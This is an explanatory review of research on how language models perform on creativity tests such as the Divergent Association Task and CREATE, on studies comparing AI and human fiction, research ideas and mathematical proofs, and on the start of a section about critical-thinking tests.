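Language models may have memorised answers to these tests, because psychologists have published the tests and sample answers for decades. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) say that models have often seen standard test items during training, while human participants mostly haven't seen them. The effect on scores depends on the test. A model trained on the RAT's answer key can score full marks. The AUT has no answer key, but there are many published lists of uses for a brick. Domanti and colleagues note that answers to the AUT may be in the training data, but that a model won't necessarily repeat them.

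A model can learn what the DAT rewards, even though the test has no right answer to memorise. In a second experiment, Nakajima's team told the models only to "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score", without saying that the words should differ from one another. Most model families then scored higher than they had with the normal instructions. The most likely reason is that their training data included information about the DAT, though the word "divergent" in the name is also a hint. It is unclear how many points such information adds to the scores in the previous section, because the instructions there described the task without naming it.

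Wadhwa's team responded with a test for models, called CREATE, built from a large database of facts. Each of its 931 questions asks for as many connections as possible between two things. One asks how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A possible answer is that Vettel drove for the Toro Rosso team, as did Max Verstappen, who is Piquet's partner. An answer scores higher if its facts are true, if few people share each link (a small racing team counts for more than a nationality) and if it differs from the other answers. The questions are less familiar than asking for uses of a brick, and random words would score nothing.

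The strongest models scored highest on CREATE, but telling models to "be creative" made little difference. The total score correlated only moderately (0.55) with the researchers' own judgements of creativity. CREATE also rewards knowing a lot of trivia, a different bias from the DAT's that may be no smaller.

### Adding a cue word

Nakajima's team extended the DAT to cover the half of the definition of creativity that it leaves out. Their Conditional Divergent Association Task gives a cue word and asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but all related to the cue. For "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered *fragmentation*, *diversity*, *harmony*, *whole*, *difference*, *separation*, *aggregate*, *coalition*, *relationship* and *inclusion*.

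The researchers compute novelty exactly as in the DAT. For appropriateness, they average the following over the first seven valid words:

appropriateness = 100 × (1 + cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the embeddings of the cue and the word. An unrelated word scores about 100 and the cue itself would score 200. A model first has to pass a gate, which means that over 539 cues its words must be reliably closer to the cue than random nouns are. Its score is then its average novelty. Random nouns are very novel but fail the gate, so the trick that beats the DAT doesn't work here.

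All 15 models passed. Small, fast models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku generally produced more novel words, and larger ones produced words that fitted the cue more closely. No model family ranked first on both novelty and fit. Raising the temperature made several of the small models more novel but barely changed some of the large ones, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that later training reduces novelty, though they didn't vary the training to test it.

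The researchers' claim that smaller models "often show the most creativity" depends on how the score works. The gate is easy to pass. By their calculation, about eleven answers would have been enough to tell even the weakest model from random nouns. After the gate, only novelty counts, so a word that barely relates to "unity" can add as much as one that fits it well. Someone who needed words for a speech on unity might prefer the larger models' lists. It is safer to read the result as a trade-off between novelty and fit, without deciding which balance of the two is more creative.

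A human baseline could help to settle that, but the study's baseline is weak. Eleven people from the researchers' lab and circle of friends supplied 99 valid lists, and none of them was a native English speaker. Their lists were closer in novelty to those of the smaller models, while many large models stayed closer to the cue than people did.

### What the scores predict

Schapiro's team checked whether models that do well on the tests also do well at creative work. They gave 55 models from ten companies the DAT, the conditional version, 30 RAT items and a newer test called PACE. In PACE, a model starts from a word such as "rock" and writes a chain of 20 words, associating each one only with the word before it. Chains that move further in meaning score higher.

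The researchers compared the scores with seven benchmarks of what models produce. Three cover creative writing, of which one ranks models by users' votes and two use AI judges. Two measure how varied a model's answers are when it receives the same open-ended request many times. Another covers the idea-combining tasks from the previous section, and the last asks for research ideas on a scientific keyword.

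They call the plain correlation between a test and a benchmark the test's validity. A high value can mislead, because a stronger model tends to do better at everything. The ranking by users' votes, for example, has a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam that the researchers use as their measure of general capability. They therefore also compute what they call specificity:

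specificity = r(X, Y − Ŷ)

Here X is the creativity test score, Y is the benchmark score, Ŷ is the benchmark score that a straight-line fit predicts from the exam result alone, and r is the correlation. Suppose two models have the same exam result, which predicts a score of 1,380 in the writing ranking for both, but one scores 1,420 and the other 1,340. The exam result doesn't account for these differences of +40 and −40. A test has high specificity if it gives the first model the higher score.

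In the table, the first number in each cell is validity and the second is specificity. Bold values are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than 5% of the time.

| Benchmark | DAT | Conditional DAT | PACE | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, users' votes | **0.49** / **0.39** | 0.00 / 0.01 | **0.71** / **0.41** | **0.62** / 0.15 |
| Writing, one AI judge | **0.76** / **0.53** | 0.04 / 0.01 | **0.71** / 0.30 | **0.44** / 0.08 |
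| Writing, several AI judges | **0.61** / **0.68** | 0.29 / 0.39 | **0.76** / **0.52** | **0.51** / 0.28 |
| Varied answers (Hivemind) | 0.30 / −0.01 | 0.25 / 0.31 | −0.05 / 0.07 | −0.24 / −0.12 |
| Varied answers (NoveltyBench) | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.17 | −0.02 / −0.01 |
| Combining ideas | **0.69** / 0.32 | −0.06 / −0.26 | **0.70** / 0.22 | **0.58** / 0.14 |
| Research ideas | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.05 / −0.04 | **0.44** / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.07 |

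The RAT predicts writing quality, but it predicts little once the exam result is controlled for, so it ranks models in much the same order as a general exam would. Its specificity is 0.15, far below the mathematical limit. If a test has validity *v* and the benchmark has a correlation of *R* with the exam, specificity can't exceed *v*√(1 − *R*²) + |*R*|√(1 − *v*²). At the RAT's validity of 0.62, this limit is about 0.99. By contrast, a test that predicted the users' votes perfectly could reach only 0.49, because it would also predict much of the exam result.

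The DAT is the only one of the four tests with significant validity and specificity on all three writing benchmarks. Judging by the squared correlations, it accounts for 24% of the differences between models on the benchmark based on users' votes, 58% on the one with a single AI judge and 37% on the one with several. It accounts for 15%, 28% and 46%, respectively, of the differences that the exam leaves unexplained. By the same measure, the AUT accounts for 3% to 5% of the differences in people's creative achievement.

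That contrast makes the DAT look somewhat better than it is. The 55 models range from tiny ones to the strongest available when the study began, and correlations tend to be larger in a group that varies more. The largest validity, 0.76, comes from a benchmark on which a single AI model, Claude Sonnet, judged the stories, and the smallest comes from the one on which people voted. The benchmark with several AI judges covers only 21 of the models. I would give the most weight to the users' votes. On that benchmark, the DAT explains about a quarter of the differences between models, and perhaps a seventh of the differences that general capability doesn't explain.

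Other evidence suggests that the DAT measures a real ability in models. In an earlier experiment that Schapiro and colleagues cite, amplifying the parts of a model that matter most for divergent thinking raised both its DAT scores and people's ratings of its creativity on longer tasks. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues offer weaker support. They found that GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on the DAT and also wrote more divergent haikus, film synopses and very short stories, but they measured the writing mainly by semantic distance, which the DAT also uses.

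The conditional DAT predicted none of the seven benchmarks, although its design follows the definition of creativity more closely. On the users' votes, its appropriateness half had a validity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.33, both significant, while the novelty half's values were close to zero. Among current models, staying close to a cue seems to be a better indicator of writing ability than spreading out around it.

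None of the tests predicted how varied a model's answers are. This is surprising for the DAT, which is designed to reward variety, but the two benchmarks of variety cover only 25 and 27 models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate link could still exist. The word lists themselves are better evidence of a gap between the two abilities.

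### The same words again

GPT-5.4 had the highest average DAT score of the 55 models. When scored with GloVe alone, as people were, it averaged 91.7, about two human standard deviations above the human average and higher than the average of the top tenth of people. The prompt omitted the usual ban on specialised vocabulary, which probably raised its score. At a temperature of 1.0, 39 of its 40 lists included the word "quasar", and the 40 lists together used 98 different words out of a possible 400.

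Schapiro and colleagues call it jagged creativity when a model connects distant ideas well in a single answer but hardly varies its answers when asked again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fifth on the DAT but put "justice" in all 40 of its lists. Not every model repeats itself this much. Cohere's Command R+, which ranked 14th, used 351 different words and put no word in more than 7 lists.

Raising the temperature to 2.0 changed little for GPT-5.4, which then used "quasar" every time. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Nakajima and colleagues report that the Claude models they tested don't accept temperatures above 1.0, so the higher setting may have had no effect on it. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that repetition fell as temperature rose in the older GPT-4.

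Instruction tuning appears to cause much of the repetition. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after it:

| Model | DAT score before | DAT score after | Different words before | Different words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 |
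| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 |
| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 |

The results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. After tuning, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B gave nearly the same list 40 times, while Llama 3.1 8B kept most of its variety and still gained almost five points. So a higher score doesn't have to mean less variety, though it usually did here. All five models are small, and the comparison is hard to repeat on the largest models because the companies that make them rarely release the untuned versions.

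People's answers overlap far less than a model's. In the 100,000-person study, the most common word was "car", in 1.4% of lists, followed by "dog" (1.2%) and "tree" (1.0%). "Microscope" was in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's. But the human lists come from 100,000 different people, while each model's lists come from one program that starts afresh each time. A single person who forgot each attempt might also keep writing "car". No one can run that experiment, so the counts don't prove that a model has a narrower imagination than an individual.

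The repetition changes what a model's average score means. When 500 people take the DAT, each makes up their own list. If a model returns nearly the same good list 500 times, its average has a tiny margin of error but describes little more than one list. Domanti and colleagues found similarly little variation on the AUT. The average originality scores of 81 separate ChatGPT-4o chats all fell between 1.93 and 2.07, whereas the scores of 81 students ranged from 1.57 to 2.44.

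Domanti and colleagues also compared how words are connected in the memory of students and of ChatGPT-4o. They built networks from lists of animals, foods and free associations, linking words that tended to appear together. People with more original ideas tend to have networks with short paths between words and few isolated clusters, and the more original students did too. ChatGPT-4o had the most rigid network, yet it outscored the less original students. Psychologists' explanation for high scores in people therefore doesn't fit this model. However, this is only one model, and its lead over those students was tiny (1.99 against 1.97), though larger for each participant's three best ideas.

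### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching between models gives users less variety than one would hope, because different models also tend to give similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 models. They measured similarity as the cosine between the embeddings of two whole answers. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and pairs of different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

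A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The original paper compares it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, but its authors now describe that range as only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison. It pairs answers from the original study that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real but smaller effect remains.

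Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, a request for a metaphor about time. The paper describes two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In its data, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90% of answers and weaving in about 3%, with many rarer images. This corrects the paper's description, but it doesn't make the models look any more inventive. They add that "time" was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that people too have compared time to a river since antiquity.

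*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with human answers to the same requests, which neither team had. From a public collection of chats written by volunteers, the researchers chose 390 requests in 13 languages, most of which at least three people had answered. They collected 50 answers to each from 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

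The first figure has the same flaw as the word counts above, because it compares one model with several people. Comparing different models with different people is fairer and gives a gap of 0.093, a little under half of the 0.200 gap for a single model. Both are worth reporting because, as Davey and colleagues point out, most people hear from many other people but consult the same model, so the single-model figure is closer to what users experience. The single-model gap also appeared in all 13 languages when the researchers counted shared strings of letters instead of using embeddings, and it hardly changed when they cut every answer to 500 characters.

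Basque was the one language in which different models' answers were less alike than people's. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, which made their answers look varied. As with the random nouns, a measure of difference alone can't separate invention from nonsense. The gap between models and people was larger in languages that a model handled well, so part of the sameness seems to come with skill in the language.

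Users can get somewhat more varied answers by rewording the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor task on 15 models. One told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. With these two, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. The number of different ideas rose from about 3.3 to 4, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

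## How original is what AI produces outside the tests?

Listing ten nouns is a stand-in for creative work. Researchers can also judge the work itself, such as a page of fiction, a research proposal that somebody then carries out, or a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades. Fiction and proofs are original in different ways, and a scheme by Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, helps to distinguish them.

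### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Boden distinguished three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people don't usually put together, as an analogy or a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity works inside an established style of thinking, which she called a conceptual space, and finds something nobody had noticed, as when a composer writes a fugue unlike any earlier one. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music have a home key.

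Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolchild who proves Pythagoras's theorem unaided is creative only in the first sense. The first sense is hard to apply to a language model, because the idea may have appeared in its training data, and an observer can rarely tell whether the model reinvented it or repeated it.

Combining is the easiest of the three to test in bulk. Wadhwa and colleagues had it in mind when they built CREATE, the benchmark from the previous section that asks for chains of facts linking two people or things. A program scores a model's whole set of chains with a sum:

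score = Σ γ^(*i* − 1) × quality(*i*) × distance(*i*)

Here *i* is the chain's place in the count. Quality is 0 if any link in the chain is false. Otherwise it runs from 1 to 5 and depends on the weakest link, the one that the most people or things share. Distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the chain differs from the most similar one already counted. Because γ is below 1, each further chain counts for a little less. At each step, the program counts the chain that adds the most.

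Suppose γ is 0.9 and a model offers three chains. The best has quality 5. A near copy of it has quality 4 but a distance of only 0.1, and a quite different chain has quality 3 and a distance of 1. The best chain adds 5, the different one adds 0.9 × 3 × 1 = 2.7, and the near copy adds 0.81 × 4 × 0.1, or about 0.3. Rewording a good idea therefore adds little to the total.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. No single model found most of the strong chains for a question, and longer reasoning did not reliably raise a model's score. Both results suggest that models combine ideas well but search only part of their stored knowledge.

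### Fiction in other writers' styles

The usual benchmarks of creative writing rank models against one another, so they can't show how models compare with human writers. In one of the AI-judged benchmarks that Schapiro and colleagues used, the model must write a story that includes a given list of characters, objects and motives, and the judges assess, among other things, whether the story uses them properly. That criterion tests fit more than novelty.

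Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared human and AI writing directly in their 2025 paper *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They asked graduates of Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them MFA students and the rest members of the public, compared pairs of passages without knowing which came from a machine.

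At first the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, and the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for the AI passages was 0.13 on quality of writing and 0.16 on faithfulness to the author's style. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference, and a lower one means that readers preferred the human passages. Lay readers gave mixed verdicts. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on each author's complete works. The experts now preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for style, and the lay readers also shifted towards the AI passages.

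Much of what the experts had disliked was a recognizable AI style. AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages from the first round and 3% of those from the fine-tuned model, and the researchers attributed the reversal partly to the disappearance of habits such as clichés. But the improvement was in imitation. The fine-tuned model learned each author's style from all of that author's books and then wrote another half-page in it. In Boden's terms, it was exploring a space that someone else had built. The contest was fair because the human competitors had the same assignment, but it could not test whether a model would develop a style worth imitating. The 450-word passages were also too short to show whether a writer can sustain a plot.

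Readers without literary training judge AI writing more favorably than trained readers do. In 2024 Porter and Machery showed untrained readers a mix of poems by ten well-known poets and ChatGPT poems in the same poets' styles. The readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence from an AI.

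Experts and lay readers can judge the same writing differently because an image that an editor has seen hundreds of times may be new to someone who reads two novels a year. A claim that AI writes as well as people therefore needs to specify the readers as well as the writers. Lay readers are the right judges of a greeting card, but a literary magazine would do better to ask experts.

### Plans and research proposals

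In *Artificial Intelligence and the creative process*, Byrge, Guzik and Gilde entered GPT-4o in an international problem-solving contest for schools. Entrants had to consider how emerging uses of AI would affect work, play and learning. They identified challenges, chose one underlying problem, proposed solutions, ranked them by their own criteria and wrote an action plan. Judges scored GPT-4o's three entries among 68 entries from teams in grades 7 to 9, without knowing that any came from a machine.

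One AI entry had the highest overall score. The AI entries averaged 8.8 out of 10 for effectiveness, and the students averaged 4.8. For creative strength, the averages were 7.6 and 5.0. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, which Byrge and colleagues interpret as a sign of a possible weakness in current models. That interpretation is doubtful because there were only three AI entries, the gap was about one standard deviation of the students' scores, and another analysis in the study found it significant. GPT-4o was probably ahead on creative strength too, though by less than on effectiveness. But the students were young teenagers, the subject was AI, and the judges could assess only the plans, not the results of carrying them out.

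LiveIdeaBench, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, tests how well language models generate scientific ideas from very little context. According to Schapiro and colleagues, a model receives one keyword from one of 18 disciplines and proposes a research idea. A panel of language models then scores the idea on originality, feasibility, clarity and flexibility, and on whether it is usable at all. QwQ-32B-preview, a fairly small model, scored higher on originality than much larger ones, so the benchmark doesn't simply reproduce a ranking by general capability.

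A high originality mark from this panel means that other language models found the idea original. The single keyword also makes it harder to compare the ideas with people's. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) warns that in such open-ended settings, differences may come from the choice of topic, prior knowledge or a generic way of writing papers. The study therefore gives models the titles and abstracts of earlier work related to a human idea and asks them to find a gap in that work.

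The most informative evidence on research ideas comes from two linked studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford. In the first, specialists in natural-language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, rated ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. As summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system drafted 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, and reviewers gave its ideas 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human experts' ideas. They rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference wasn't significant.

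In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without learning its source. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The ratings below are on a scale of 1 to 10.

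| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, and lower on all four afterwards. Their ratings fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. It is less clear whether the human ideas ended up better. If every review counts as separate evidence, the human ideas have a significant lead on effectiveness, excitement and the overall score. But each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project aren't independent. When each project counts once, no difference in the final ratings is significant. It is therefore safe to conclude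 only that the AI ideas lost their lead.

Differences in how people carried out the ideas explain little of this fall. Participants changed about three experimental details per project whether the idea came from AI or a human, and reviewers rated the two groups' code almost identically. Participants with AI ideas spent fewer hours on average, 94 against 113, which may have hurt their results. In six projects based on AI ideas, they dropped a planned evaluation by human judges, but Si and colleagues found that this explained only a small part of the fall.

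The selection of the AI ideas probably matters more. The tournament picked the proposals that looked most promising on paper from 4,000, and no human participant had that many attempts. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results. Even the novelty rating fell by a full point, although the core method stayed the same, perhaps because a complete paper makes it easier to see how close the method is to existing work. For both human and AI ideas, ratings before execution only weakly predicted ratings afterwards, and the AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to excite them less once finished.

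The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about current models. The method still gives reason to be cautious about any study that scores ideas only on paper, including LiveIdeaBench.

### Proofs of open problems

In mathematics, judges don't have to guess whether an idea will work, because a proof is either correct or not. An answer to a question that specialists have failed to settle for decades is also very unlikely to be in a model's training data. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. More results followed in the next two months.

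One of them concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices, so trying them all takes about a billion steps for 30 variables, and each added variable doubles the work. Faster algorithms existed, but their running time still grew as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed number *c*. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth, a conjecture called the exponential time hypothesis. Researchers then used it as an assumption to prove that many other problems are hard.

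Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so that the ratio between the two shrinks towards zero. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at about the same time, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its exponent as roughly

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

up to a constant factor. That fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, the exponent is the whole of *n* when *n* is 65,536, three quarters of *n* when *n* is 2^64, and half of *n* when *n* is 2^256, a 78-digit number.

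The algorithm has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that even the algorithm's best version tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers everything that fits in a computer's memory. The algorithm's value is theoretical, because its purpose was to settle whether a widely used assumption is true, and it showed that the assumption is false.

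People contributed little to the discovery. By Anthropic's account, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens without human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another simpler refutation a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

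Anthropic also formalised its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes every step of a proof in Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. This is much stricter than a referee's reading, but Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points out that somebody still has to translate the theorem itself into Lean. If the translation is wrong, the program will be checking a correct proof of a different statement. Szeider examined the statement in OpenAI's Lean file and found that it expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

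Where the parts of such a proof come from is clearer in another case. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that a certain kind of formula must depend noticeably on at least one of its inputs. The formula is a polynomial *p* in many variables that are each 0 or 1, and its value always lies between 0 and 1. In symbols, some variable has an influence of at least

poly(Var(*p*) / *d*)

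where *d* is the polynomial's degree, Var(*p*) measures how much its value varies over random inputs, and "poly" stands for some fixed power, up to a constant. Influence measures how much flipping a variable changes the value. A polynomial that averages 100 bits changes by only 0.01 when one bit flips, but its value also stays close to 0.5 on nearly all inputs, so the conjecture allows its influences to be small.

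The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced the proof on 6 November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), together with a complete Lean version. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, commented that it rules out a class of quantum speedups that most experts already doubted. Unlike the 3-SAT result, which overturned a working assumption, this proof confirmed an expectation that nobody had managed to prove. In 2019, Aaronson had blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

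David Turturean found the proof with the company's research system and a non-public Anthropic model. He then shared it with four researchers at MIT and Stanford, who worked through it with help from Anthropic's public models. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into four main steps and relates each to existing mathematics. For example, it compares one step with a conjecture by Lovett and Zhang and another with the known result Reimer's butterfly lemma. The proof is therefore closely related to existing work, and its novelty lies in the new steps and how they fit together. Boden would probably have called that exploring, with some combining.

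The human share is much harder to judge in the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI released on 24 November. A polytope is a shape with flat sides and corners in any number of dimensions. The conjecture was that a path along a polytope's edges joins any two corners in a number of steps that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the number of dimensions and sides. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it.

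Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that specialists had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, and that most would not have bet either way. She accepts the disproof because of its Lean certificate, though she has not read the argument. She quotes an AI estimate that the smallest counterexample has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the work took, what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers guided it. The result is new and correct, but outsiders can't tell how much of the credit belongs to the model.

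These theorems are stronger evidence of creativity than any score on a word-association test, since no one had proved them before and they can be shown to be correct. However, they don't come with the usual kind of human baseline. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it received for the October release. That would be a poor exam score, but it is extraordinary given that specialists had left those problems unsolved. The companies also publish their successes, which come mostly from internal models that the public can't use.

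Mathematicians' opinions vary on how original AI's results are. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the analysis of algorithms, had spent several weeks on an open problem before Claude Opus 4.6 solved it. Willison (2026) quotes him celebrating a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". Gasarch joked in October that AI, unlike most mathematicians, was merely combining known ideas and writing them up badly. The joke is that mathematicians combine known ideas too. People formulated all the problems described here, so solving them doesn't test whether AI can choose a question worth twenty years of other people's effort, which is also a creative achievement.

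Of the kinds of creativity, transformation has the thinnest evidence, and experts disagree about how near it is. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 4 November 2026), Fortnow said he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. But he still believed that P versus NP, the most famous open question in his field, needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

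Three weeks later OpenAI's AI proved that no method can multiply two large *n* × *n* tables of numbers in substantially fewer than *n*^2.25 steps. This limit matches the fastest known method, which an AI discovered in October. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving any such limit above *n*^2 to be much easier than P versus NP. If he was right about the difficulty, the proof counts against Fortnow's prediction. But the problem may have been easier than specialists thought, and they will need time to find out whether the proof contains a new technique or an old one that nobody had pushed far enough.

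## How do language models score on tests of critical thinking?

Tests of critical thinking include judgements that no program can settle, such as whether to believe a letter in a newspaper. Researchers have used these tests on language models for less time than they have used creativity tests. On multiple-choice reasoning exams, the best models score as high as the strongest people. Their results vary much more when they have to judge an argument without a list of options, and many of the studies have no human baseline.

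### How psychologists test people

The Watson-Glaser test is the oldest of the well-known critical thinking tests. According to *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), employers still use it widely on job applicants, and researchers use it to check whether teaching programmes work. Its five parts cover inference, hidden assumptions, deduction, interpretation and the evaluation of arguments. In the inference part, candidates read a short passage and decide whether a statement is true, probably true, probably false or false, or whether the passage gives too little information. The California Critical Thinking Skills Test follows the definition that Facione's panel agreed on. Ennis co-wrote the Cornell tests, which have one level for schoolchildren and another for students and adults. All three are multiple-choice, and the score depends on how many answers match the key.

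These tests are quick and can be statistically sound, but *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues) reports doubts over how much they show about real problems.

Ennis and Eric Weir designed a more demanding exercise, the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test. Candidates read a fictional letter to a newspaper that argues for a ban on overnight street parking, then write a reply judging each of the letter's eight paragraphs and the letter as a whole. Nobody tells them which paragraphs are faulty or what the faults are. For each paragraph, a marker gives −1 for a wrong judgement, 0 for no judgement, 1 for a correct judgement without a reason, 2 for one with a partly adequate reason and 3 for one with a good reason. The overall verdict earns up to 5, so the maximum score is 29.

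The table shows how the marking works on an invented letter arguing that a town should close its high street to cars. The real letter is much longer.

| The letter | The candidate's reply | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Of 30 people I asked at the bus stop, 27 want the street closed. | Bus passengers are likelier than most to want fewer cars, so this tells us little about the town. | 3 |
| Either we close the street or the shops will die. | This is a weak argument. | 1 |
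| Shops in the next town took 8% more in the year after its street closed. | This is strong, because it is real evidence. | −1 |
| The letter as a whole | It has one good reason and two bad ones, so the case isn't proved. | 2 (of 5) |

The candidate scores 5 out of 14. The reply about the shops is correct but doesn't mention other ways to help them, such as cheaper parking. The candidate loses a mark on the 8% figure because takings may have risen just as much in towns that kept their cars.

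Cognitive reflection problems test something narrower, the habit of checking an answer that comes easily. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) uses a newer item, which asks how many workers it takes to wrap six toys in two hours if three workers can wrap three toys in one hour. The correct answer is three, though six is tempting.

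Like many convergent problems, each reflection problem has one right answer and needs a little arithmetic. The score is relevant to critical thinking only because people who don't check their answers fall for a tempting wrong one.

### Tempting wrong answers

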